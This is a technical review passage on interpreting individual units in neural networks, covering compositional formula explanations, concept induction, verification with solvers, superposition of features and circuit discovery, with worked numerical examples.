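
### Compositional explanations

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended an earlier method, Network Dissection, that gives each unit a single label such as "water". They studied the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network trained to recognise types of scene. The layer has 512 feature maps, and they treat each map as one unit, the broader of the two meanings described in the first section. Their procedure has five steps:

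1. Run a collection of annotated photographs through the network and stretch the unit's feature map to the size of each photograph.
2. Mark every pixel where the activation is among the top 0.5% for that unit. These pixels form the on-mask.
3. For each concept, take the mask of all pixels that carry its label. There are 1,105 concepts, which include scenes, objects, parts of objects and colours.
4. Combine the concept masks pixel by pixel with "and", "or" and "not".
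5. Search for the formula whose mask overlaps most with the on-mask.

The cut-off in step 2 is much stricter than the usual one for ReLU units, so a pixel where the unit is only weakly active counts as off.

The overlap score is the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one of them, counted over all the photographs together. Suppose the on-mask has 100 pixels, the mask for "water" has 120, and they share 60. Then 100 + 120 − 60 = 160 pixels are in at least one mask, and the IoU is 60/160 = 0.375. The "water" mask covers 60% of the on-mask, and half of its pixels are in the on-mask. The IoU is lower than either figure because it is reduced both by on-mask pixels outside the "water" mask and by "water" pixels outside the on-mask.

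Now suppose that 45 of the water pixels are blue, and that only five of these are in the on-mask. Excluding blue removes 40 wrong pixels and five right ones. Adding "river" might then contribute 20 new pixels, 15 of them in the on-mask:

| Formula | Pixels in its mask | Shared with the on-mask | In at least one mask | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 120 | 60 | 160 | 0.375 |
| water and not blue | 75 | 55 | 120 | 0.458 |
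| (water and not blue) or river | 95 | 70 | 125 | 0.560 |

Once the concept masks exist, "and", "or" and "not" determine the formula's mask exactly, and repeating the count gives the same IoU. But the formula is fitted to the unit, and how well they match depends on the concept list, the cut-off and the photographs. The formula would describe the unit exactly only if the IoU were 1, and then only for that cut-off and those photographs.

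Mu and Andreas look for formulas with a beam search. The search scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten best. It then joins each of these to every other concept in every allowed way, keeps the ten best results, and repeats this step. It can miss the best formula when the concepts in it score poorly until they are combined.

### What longer formulas add

The average IoU was 0.059 with one concept per unit and 0.099 with up to ten, an increase of 68%. Both scores are low. If a formula's mask and the on-mask were the same size, an IoU of 0.099 would mean that only 18% of each mask overlapped the other. But the on-mask covers just 0.5% of all pixels, so a formula that was true everywhere would score 0.005, about a twentieth of the average with up to ten concepts.

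Some of the increase comes from the scoring. Suppose a formula's mask shares *s* pixels with the on-mask, and the two masks together cover *u* pixels. Joining another concept with "or" adds *a* pixels where the unit is on and *e* pixels where it is off. The *u* pixels already include the whole on-mask, so the score changes from *s*/*u* to (*s* + *a*)/(*u* + *e*), which is higher whenever *a*/*e* is greater than *s*/*u*. At a score of 0.059, a concept needs only about six "on" pixels for every 100 "off" pixels to raise the score. Such a concept is still related to the unit, since only one pixel in 200 is on overall, but it would be a poor description by itself. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) warn in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* that longer formulas can raise the IoU artificially.

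Longer formulas can also correct a misleading label. The best single concept for unit 106 is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula scores 0.17 and includes pitches, baseball fields, and tennis, volleyball and badminton courts, but excludes football fields. The unit therefore seems to respond to sports grounds in general. Longer formulas also distinguish units better. Fifteen units shared the single-concept label "pool table", but no two units had the same ten-concept formula.

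Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. The other 31% were polysemantic, meaning they responded to at least some unrelated things. A formula can look like a random list even when the unit responds to one visual pattern. For example, "cradle or autobus or fire escape" describes a unit that appears to detect vertical rails, for which the dataset has no label.

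The formulas also helped Mu and Andreas find errors in the classifier. One of the units that contribute most to the label "swimming hole" responds to water that is not blue. When the researchers made the water in a swimming hole blue, the network changed its label to "grotto", and so did several other networks trained on the same scenes. The researchers suspect a bias in the training data. Another unit contributes to "clean room" but also responds to ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the label from "corridor" to "clean room". Other networks did not make this mistake. The researchers built these examples by hand, so the results show that a partial description can be used to predict an error, but not how often such predictions succeed. Mu and Andreas also caution that the formulas don't prove causation, which would require intervening on the units.

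### The best formula within a search space

A beam search can miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents the first method guaranteed to find it, within a restricted set of formulas. Each formula uses at most a fixed number of concepts, usually three, and doesn't repeat any. It adds them one at a time with "or", "and" or "and not", which excludes formulas such as "(A and B) or (C and D)". With 1,198 concepts, there are still about 15 billion formulas of up to three concepts, counting equivalent ones separately.

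The method avoids scoring most formulas exactly by calculating upper and lower bounds on their scores. Suppose again that the on-mask has 100 pixels. "Water" covers 60 pixels inside it and 60 outside, while "river" covers 30 inside and 10 outside. Without checking where the two concepts overlap, we know that "water or river" covers between 60 and 90 pixels inside the on-mask and between 60 and 70 outside. Its IoU is therefore at least 60/170 ≈ 0.35 and at most 90/160 ≈ 0.56. If some other formula is certain to score at least 0.6, the search can discard "water or river" without computing its mask.

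The method also calculates such limits for all the formulas that could extend a partial formula, so it can discard them together. It always continues with the most promising candidate and stops when no remaining formula could beat the best one found. For units of a ResNet and 1,198 overlapping concepts, it computed the exact IoU of only 47 formulas per unit on average. The search took about 96 minutes per unit, similar to the original beam search, while faster versions of beam search took about two minutes.

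La Rosa and Gilpin then compared the best formulas with those from beam search in three networks. The averages below cover only the units where the two searches gave different formulas.

| Network | Units with different formulas | Average IoU, beam search | Average IoU, best formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

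The improvements are small, so beam search was not the main reason for the low scores. La Rosa and Gilpin follow earlier work in treating a unit as uninterpretable if its IoU is below 0.04. Even the best formulas in the search space barely exceed that on average for these DenseNet units.

Two formulas can also have the same score and mean different things. For one unit, beam search found "(ball pit or flower) and not dining room", while the optimal search found "(flower and not dining room) or ball pit". Both have the highest possible score. They disagree only about a ball pit in a dining room, where the first implies that the unit would be off and the second that it would be on. The dataset contains no such picture, so there is no evidence for either claim.

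### Other activation levels

The top 0.5% of activations are a small part of what a unit does. La Rosa and colleagues used a standard clustering algorithm to divide each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges, then searched for a separate three-concept formula for each range. They found that changing the cut-off changes the formula. One unit responds to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rises. Another has formulas about windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges.

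The average IoU over the five ranges was 0.15, compared with 0.08 for formulas of the same length at the usual cut-off. The lowest range scored 0.27 and the highest only 0.09. Some of the improvement may come from the size of the ranges, because a range that contains many pixels is easier to match. If a range contained a quarter of all pixels, for instance, a formula that was true everywhere would score 0.25.

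The formulas for the lowest range are also mostly uninformative. Many are lists of colours, such as "black or blue or grey", and the same few recur across units. La Rosa and colleagues found that untrained networks, whose weights are random, produce formulas of this kind in every range. In the trained ResNet-18, 93% of the formulas for the lowest range were of this kind, compared with 37% for the next range and almost none for the top three. A high IoU therefore doesn't always mean that a unit has learned the concepts in its formula.

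Considering all five ranges, La Rosa and colleagues also estimate that about 85% of units are polysemantic, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found for the highest activations. Both figures depend on personal judgements about which concepts are related.

IoU is a reasonable measure for these comparisons. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) compares 18 measures and finds that IoU passes its sanity tests for missing and extra labels, although correlation and two others performed better overall. Recall, the share of the on-mask that a formula covers, fails these tests. Its weakness is that a formula that is true everywhere has perfect recall.

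### Other concepts and other images

Someone has to outline every concept in every photograph before the search can begin, and a formula can't include a concept that nobody outlined. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, replace the human annotators with a segmentation model, a network that marks the parts of an image that match a written word. The user supplies any list of words, the model marks where each one appears, and the search proceeds as before.

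On the scene classifier, explanations based on the segmentation model's masks had an average IoU of 0.079 in the highest activation range, compared with 0.070 for those based on human annotations. But the two sets of explanations shared only 56% of their labels in that range. Some of the differing labels were near-synonyms, such as "CD player" and "video player", while others came from mistakes by the segmentation model, which often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines. The wording of a formula can therefore change considerably with the source of the masks, even when the unit and the photographs stay the same.

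An open vocabulary also lets users add missing concepts. The first formula for one unit contained "trade name", with an IoU of 0.093. The highlighted areas looked like shops and shop windows, which were not on the concept list. After La Rosa and Gilpin added them, the search included them in the formula and the IoU rose. Users can't force a label onto a unit by adding it to the list, because the search uses a new concept only if it improves the score.

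The choice of photographs matters just as much. La Rosa and Gilpin first used annotated photographs of general scenes to examine a network that identifies bird species. The best-matching labels for high activations included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22. These scores are well above the usual averages, but neither concept is relevant to telling birds apart. The researchers call such labels hallucinations, though the labels may accurately describe how the units respond to pool tables and cars, which the network was never trained to handle.

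With bird photographs and a suitable list of words, the formulas referred to species, colours and body parts. In a study, 100 participants rated the relevance of these formulas at 4.30 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.51 for the formulas from general scenes.

### Concept induction

Concept induction works with whole images instead of pixel masks. Given images that should satisfy a description and images that shouldn't, a program searches for a logical expression that separates the two groups. The program can use background knowledge, such as the fact that every skyscraper is a building, to deduce that an image labelled "skyscraper" also satisfies "building".

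*Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) applies this to a layer of 64 hidden units in a network that distinguishes ten types of scene. Its background knowledge is a hierarchy of about two million classes from Wikipedia. The researchers ran 1,370 annotated images through the network and noted each unit's highest activation. Images that reached at least 80% of this maximum were positive examples, images at or below 20% were negative examples, and the search ignored the rest. The researchers describe these cut-offs as ad hoc.

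Fourteen units never activated, and the program found a label for each of the other 50. It ranked candidate labels by coverage, the fraction of example images that a label classifies correctly. Coverage was above 0.96 for all 50, but it can be high even for a useless label. With ten positive images and 990 negative ones, a label that applies to no image has a coverage of 0.99.

Dalal and colleagues therefore tested the labels on new images. They searched Google Images for each label, ran most of the results through the network, and counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of its images activated the unit. This confirmed 20 of the 50 labels. The table shows three of the confirmed labels and one that failed.

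| Unit | Label | Coverage | Images of the label that activated the unit | Other images that activated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | crosswalk | 0.994 | 88.7% | 28.9% |
| 41 | open fireplace and coffee table | 0.992 | 88.5% | 16.4% |
| 43 | central reservation | 0.986 | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| 60 | paper towels and jar | 0.999 | 0% | 1.2% |

The researchers then used the remaining search results to check whether the 20 units responded more strongly to images for their own label than to other images. The difference was statistically significant for 19 of them. A label can describe a unit poorly even when this difference is significant. Thirteen of the 20 units also activated for more than half of the other images, though some of those images came from searches for similar labels.

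The percentages probably don't measure what the paper states. By its definition, an image activates a unit only if it reaches 80% of the unit's maximum, which is 8.72 for unit 1. In the second test, 91% of the crosswalk images supposedly reached this level, which is impossible if their median activation was 4.13. The results make sense if the percentages count every image with an activation above zero. In that case, the confirmed labels describe when the units are on at all, while the search that produced the labels used only strong activations as positive examples.

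A confirmed label may not be the only one that fits. Dalal and colleagues also tested the second-ranked label for each unit and confirmed 14. For unit 3, both the first label, "night table", and the second, "pillow", passed. The unit may respond to bedrooms in general, or to some visual property that bedrooms share, and object labels can't distinguish these possibilities. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) addresses this limitation by using measured properties of image patches instead of object names, and applies concept induction at three depths of a network rather than only near the output.

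## Testing a description and judging what it reveals

Formulas built from named features usually match a unit only partly. A formula derived from the weights should match exactly, but an algebra mistake, a rounded weight or a different convention about zero can make it wrong. Even a correct formula can be too long to use, or can describe a unit that has no effect on the label. It therefore makes sense to first compare the formula with the unit over the whole domain, or on new and unusual inputs if that is impossible, then consider its length, and finally force the unit on and off to see whether the output changes.

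### Comparing the formula with the unit

When a domain has few inputs, one can compare the formula with the unit on all of them. Suppose someone describes the three-input unit with weights 1.15, 0.95 and −1.05 as "A or B is white, and C is black". This description is wrong for one of the eight inputs. When all three pixels are white, it gives "off", but the pre-activation is 0.53, so the unit is on. One counterexample shows that a description is not exact, and it often suggests how to correct it. Here, adding "or A and B are both white" makes the description correct.

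Trying every input is easy for a filter with nine binary inputs and feasible for a 5 by 5 patch of black-or-white pixels. For larger domains, a solver can search for an input on which the formula and the unit disagree. The formula is wrong if the solver finds such an input, and exact if it proves that none exists. If the solver runs out of time first, the test is inconclusive.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a way to make such comparisons for ReLU networks. Its "siamese encoding" places two networks side by side and gives both the same input. A solver then tries to prove a limit on the difference between their outputs. The paper uses this method to compare a network with a part of itself, but it would also work for a formula rewritten as a small network. The problem is NP-hard, so some searches don't finish. In the main experiments, which used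 small networks and allowed 45 seconds of search per question, between 1% and 5% of the checks ended without an answer.

A proof also covers only the inputs it is stated for. A description that is exact for black-or-white pixels can fail for grey ones, as happened with the ReLU version of the two-pixel edge unit.

### New and unusual inputs

If a full comparison is impossible, we can test the description on inputs that were not used to derive it. If it agrees with the unit on all of n randomly chosen inputs, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n. For the 10,000 test images of MNIST, that limit is 0.03%. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) report a limit of 0.00374% for one part of their explanation of a network, after that part made no errors on about 80,000 test inputs. These limits apply only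 to inputs from the same source as the test inputs.

If a unit is rarely on, a useless description can agree with it on almost every input, for example by always predicting "off". The coverage of concept labels has the same problem. Reporting the error rate separately for inputs that turn the unit on and inputs that leave it off shows when this happens.

Unusual inputs can reveal errors in a description that ordinary images do not. For a step unit, one can take each pixel combination that supposedly guarantees the unit is on and set all the other pixels to their least favourable values. For a ReLU unit on grey images, one can choose images just either side of the supposed boundary. If the description came from recorded codewords, the test should include inputs that produce unseen codewords and inputs that share a codeword but differ in magnitudes.

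A directed search can find failures that random changes miss. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network mislabel it. For one small MNIST network, changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, made it misclassify every training image. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. A similar search could try to raise a hidden unit's pre-activation while keeping the unit's description false of the image.

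### Whether the description is short enough to use

The formula for the unit that needs 13 white pixels out of 25 is correct, but it lists millions of pixel combinations, more than anyone could read, so it explains very little. Other forms, such as a count, an inequality or a decision diagram, are worth trying before concluding that a unit is incomprehensible.

One way to judge whether a description is useful is to see which questions it can answer quickly. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, study nine questions about classifiers with inputs of 0 or 1 and two possible outputs. A step unit with black-or-white inputs is a classifier of this kind. These are the questions for the three-input unit, with the image in which all three pixels are white as the example where one is needed:

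| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How few of the image's white pixels can we keep, making the rest black, and still have the unit on? | One, either A or B |
| Which smallest set of its pixel values guarantees "on"? | A white and B white |
| Which nearest images turn the unit off? | Those with only A or only B changed to black |
| How many images turn the unit on? | Four |
| Which images are they? | 010, 100, 110 and 111 |
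| Does any pixel have the same value in all of them? | No |
| Is any pixel irrelevant? | No |
| For which pixels can a change from black to white never turn the unit off? | A and B |
| How far are the other "on" images from the example? | At most two pixels |

All of this is easy with eight inputs. Audemard and colleagues ask which types of classifier allow fast answers in general, meaning in time polynomial in the size of the classifier. For questions with many answers, the time between one answer and the next must be polynomial. Decision trees allow fast answers to all nine questions. Unless P = NP, networks of step units, binarised networks, random forests, boosted trees, decision lists and lists of "and" combinations joined by "or" allow fast answers to none of them.

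Many derivations produce a formula that is an "or" list of combinations, any one of which turns the unit on. Finding an image that turns the unit on is therefore easy, but finding one that leaves it off is as hard as the satisfiability problem, because the image must break every combination. The canonical form of a neural ideal makes the second search easy because it also lists the combinations that guarantee "off".

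These are worst-case results, and they depend on the size of the description. A decision tree allows fast answers relative to its size, but the tree may be enormous. For the unit that needs 13 white pixels out of 25, any decision tree has at least 10,400,600 endpoints. Each "on" endpoint corresponds to a pixel combination that guarantees "on", so there must be at least 5,200,300 of them, and the same argument gives at least as many "off" endpoints.

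### Forcing a unit on or off

Whether a unit affects the output is a separate question from what switches it on. To test this, we run the network on an input, replace the unit's state with a chosen one, and let the later layers continue as usual. In the two-pixel edge detector, h₁ is on when at least one pixel is white and h₂ is on when both are. Forcing them has these effects:

| Forced state | Inputs for which the output changes |
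|---|---|
| h₁ off | 10 and 01 |
| h₁ on | 00 |
| h₂ off | 11 |
| h₂ on | 10 and 01 |

Both units therefore affect the output. A third hidden unit could be on when the left pixel is white and have an outgoing weight of 0. "The left pixel is white" would describe it exactly, but forcing it on or off would never change the output.

Trained networks can contain many such units. Palumbo and colleagues examined a small transformer, a type of network common in language processing, that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Its last hidden layer has 512 units, but only 35 have an output weight above one millionth. One of these has a small weight and is only weakly active, so only 34 matter. Even exact descriptions of the other 478 would not help explain the network's answer.

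A nonzero weight does not guarantee that a hidden unit affects the output. In Bertossi and León's small network, forcing the value of h₁ never changes the output, because the other two hidden units always determine it.

Units can also have different effects together than separately. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x for x between 0 and 1. Setting either ReLU unit to zero changes the output, but setting both to zero does not, because their contributions cancel. The reverse happens when an output needs at least one of two identical units to be on. Forcing one off has no effect, but forcing both off does.

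Some forced states never occur naturally. For example, forcing h₁ off when both pixels are white gives the codeword 01, which no input to the edge detector can produce. The test then shows how the later layers respond to an impossible state. With a ReLU unit, researchers must also choose how strongly to turn it on. They often replace a unit's output with zero or its average, but an effect found with one value may not hold for others.

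### Two networks for one function

The edge detector can also be built from a different pair of hidden units. Let g₁ be on when the left pixel is white and the right is black, and let g₂ be on when the left is black and the right is white. As step units, they have pre-activations x₁ − x₂ − 1 and x₂ − x₁ − 1. The output unit has pre-activation g₁ + g₂ − 1, so it is on when g₁ or g₂ is on.

| Pixels | First network: h₁, h₂ | Second network: g₁, g₂ | Output of both |
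|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | off |
| 10 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | on |
| 01 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | on |
| 11 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | off |

The networks give the same output on every input, so no test of the outputs can distinguish them. But their four hidden units compute four different functions. The exact description of h₂ as "both pixels are white" is therefore a fact about the first network, and does not imply that detecting a difference between two pixels requires such a unit.

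Training can also produce a network that computes a function in a different form from the one a researcher expects. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained a network with 16 inputs, arranged in eight pairs, to give a positive answer when every pair contained at least one 1. They expected hidden units to detect pairs containing a 1. Instead, most hidden units detected pairs of zeros and had negative outgoing weights, so finding such a pair lowered the output. "Every pair contains a 1" and "no pair is all zeros" are logically equivalent, but they lead to different descriptions of the hidden units.

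### Features spread over several units

Describing units one by one assumes that individual units are a sensible way to divide up a network. Szegedy and colleagues questioned this in 2013. For MNIST and for AlexNet, an early photograph classifier, they collected the images that most strongly activated single units, then did the same for random weighted combinations of units from the same layer. Both methods produced groups of images that seemed to share a visual property, such as a rounded stroke. They concluded that the meaningful information lies in a layer's activity as a whole.

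This evidence is limited because the researchers judged the similarities by eye and looked only at the strongest activations, which reveal little about when a unit is on. Single units also have a special role in the computation because the network applies the non-linear step to each one separately. Every ReLU unit therefore has a boundary at which its contribution becomes zero, while a random combination of units has no such boundary of its own.

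Adler and colleagues argue more specifically that a network computes each feature with a set of units and uses each unit for several features. In their main example, a network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden ReLU units learned to detect whether at least one of eight input pairs had both inputs equal to 1. Eight hidden units would have been enough, one for each pair. But after training, the pair x₃ and x₁₁ had positive weights in units 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, and the pair x₉ and x₁₃ had them in units 0, 6, 8 and 14.

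Unit 4 responded to four pairs. It also responded about as strongly to x₃ and x₄, which belong to different pairs, as to the pair x₃ and x₁₁. The full network could still distinguish these cases. x₃ and x₁₁ share six units with positive outgoing weights, whereas x₃ and x₄ share only two. Unit 3, which has a negative outgoing weight, also lowers the output when x₃ and x₄ are on together.

These patterns are regular enough to recover the learned formula. The researchers compared the inputs' first-layer weights, ignoring their signs, and matched each input with the one whose weights correlated most strongly with its own. With enough training data, this identified almost all the pairs without running the network.

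They also estimated how many features such a network has room for. Suppose it has j hidden units and ℓ inputs and has to detect k combinations of four inputs. About half of the hidden units have positive outgoing weights, and about half of their incoming weights are positive, which gives jℓ/4 positive weights. A unit that helps to detect a combination uses four of these, so each combination can have about

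jℓ/(16k)

units, if we ignore overlaps. With 32 hidden units, 32 inputs and 32 combinations, that is two units per combination. The trained networks reached about this number, compared with roughly one if the signs were random. Training errors began to appear when the average fell below about 1.5 to 2. This supports the theory, although it does not prove that the lack of room caused the errors.

The experiment closest to image recognition used a row of 128 black-or-white pixels. A network with 128 hidden units had to detect whether any four neighbouring pixels were all white, which can happen in 125 places. On average, 12.77 units contributed to detection at each place. Only 70 units contributed at all, so each was used for about 23 places on average.

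Adler and colleagues then used these sets of units to predict exactly where the white sequences were. The predictions were completely correct for 82.63% of the test rows. For predicting only whether a row contained a sequence, the false positive rate was 6.82% and the false negative rate was 7.66%, compared with 0.71% and 1.65% for the network itself. The sets therefore account for much, but not all, of the network's computation. The predictions left out the units with negative outgoing weights, which may explain part of the gap. The study covers only artificial tasks with binary inputs, mostly using networks with one hidden layer, and its method for deeper networks is still largely a proposal.

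If features are spread out in this way, a correct formula for one unit may look like a jumble of unrelated conditions, and no unit's formula may match the feature that matters. But we can combine the formulas. Suppose one unit is on when at least two of the pixels p, q, r and s are white, and another is on when at least two of p, q, t and v are white. Neither unit alone detects whether p and q are both white. But on images with at most two white pixels, both units are on exactly when p and q are white. If more pixels can be white, there are exceptions, such as an image in which p, r and t are white. Joining the two formulas with "and" gives the exact condition for both units to be on, including these exceptions.

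The formulas do not show which units to combine, and a layer of 16 units has 65,519 possible sets of two or more. The weight patterns that Adler and colleagues identified can narrow the choice. Later layers also use the magnitudes of ReLU units' outputs, so combining on/off formulas may not be enough for these units.

### Standards for an explanation of a whole network

Palumbo and colleagues propose four axioms for judging an explanation that covers several steps of a computation. To apply them, a researcher divides the network and the explanation into the same number of steps. One translation turns the network's activations into symbols, such as "on" and "off", and another turns symbols back into activations. Each axiom must hold for all but a small fraction of inputs.

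| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Component equivalence | Each step of the explanation predicts the network's next state from its actual previous state |
| Prefix equivalence | The explanation predicts the network's state after each step when it starts from the input alone |
| Component replaceability | Replacing any one step of the network with the matching step of the explanation preserves the output |
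| Prefix replaceability | Replacing all steps up to any point preserves the output |

The two prefix axioms are necessary because errors can build up. If each of ten steps is wrong for 2% of inputs, the whole chain could be wrong for as many as 20%.

The researchers applied the axioms to their transformer, which receives logical formulas with ten conditions on up to five true-or-false variables. There are 32 ways to assign values to five variables, and each of the 34 important hidden units responds to formulas that are true under certain assignments. The researchers described these units with simpler descriptions that join assignments only with "or", and with decision trees, which can express any logical combination. The table gives upper limits on the error rates, at 95% confidence.

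| Descriptions | Wrong about the state of at least one of the 34 units | Network's answer changes when the descriptions replace the units |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% |
| "Or" only | 30.9% | 0.29% |

The simpler descriptions are worse at predicting the units but better at preserving the answer. One likely reason is that a single strongly active unit is enough to produce the answer "can be true", so a mistake about one unit often makes no difference when others are on. Anyone who tested only the output would have preferred the descriptions that fit the units less well. However, the first column is a strict measure, since an error rate of about 0.6% per unit would produce the 18.2% if mistakes were independent.

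The results also depend on the translations. When the researchers replaced the units, they set the activation of each unit that should be on to 2, well above their cut-off of 0.5 for "on". Without this higher value, the answer changed for 24.9% of inputs with the decision trees and 13.5% with the simpler descriptions. They also tested an existing explanation of a network that adds numbers modulo 113. The explanation matched perfectly when they treated internal values as equal if they had the same effect on later steps, but the second step failed completely when they rounded the values to one decimal place instead. Palumbo and colleagues regard their axioms as necessary but possibly not sufficient.

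### Circuits with proofs

Hadad and colleagues aim for proofs rather than the statistical evidence that the axioms give. They look for circuits, which are parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour while the remaining parts are held at fixed values. Their basic method starts with the whole network and tests one unit or filter at a time, removing it if a solver can prove that the score for the correct label stays within a set tolerance. The proof covers every image within a small distance of the chosen ones.

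They compared this method with the usual approach, which checks only the chosen images. For each circuit, they used three images from the same class. The table shows average results for their image classifiers, with all other parts set to zero.

| Dataset | Parts in the network | Parts kept, usual method | Usual circuits that hold for all nearby images | Parts kept, with proof | Time with proof |
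|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 31 units | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| German traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |

(The paper gives 31 units for the MNIST network, but its listed layers have 13, 11 and 10 units, which makes 24 hidden units and 34 in total.)

Circuits found with proofs hold for nearby images by construction, and they are only slightly larger than those found by the usual method. The usual method takes less than a second, but most of its circuits fail on some image close to the ones used to find them. This is strong evidence that agreement on a few images is a poor test.

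A second experiment kept the images fixed and let the removed parts take any values that nearby images could produce. On CIFAR-10, the circuits with proofs took about 90 minutes each and kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters (over 90%), so they simplified the network very little.

A circuit may not be the smallest possible even if removing any single component would break it. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network that combines six components by "exclusive or". The first component computes x₂, the second and third both compute x₁, the fourth and fifth both compute "x₁ exclusive or x₂", and the sixth is always 0. The whole network computes x₂. The first three components together also compute x₂, and removing any one of them breaks that circuit, but the first component alone computes x₂ too. So do the second and fourth together, which shows that two circuits with no component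 in common can explain the same output.

Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current solvers cannot handle state-of-the-art models. Each proof applies only to the neighbourhoods of a few images, and another batch of images may give a different circuit. A circuit shows which units are sufficient for an output but not what switches them on, so we still need a description of each unit in it.
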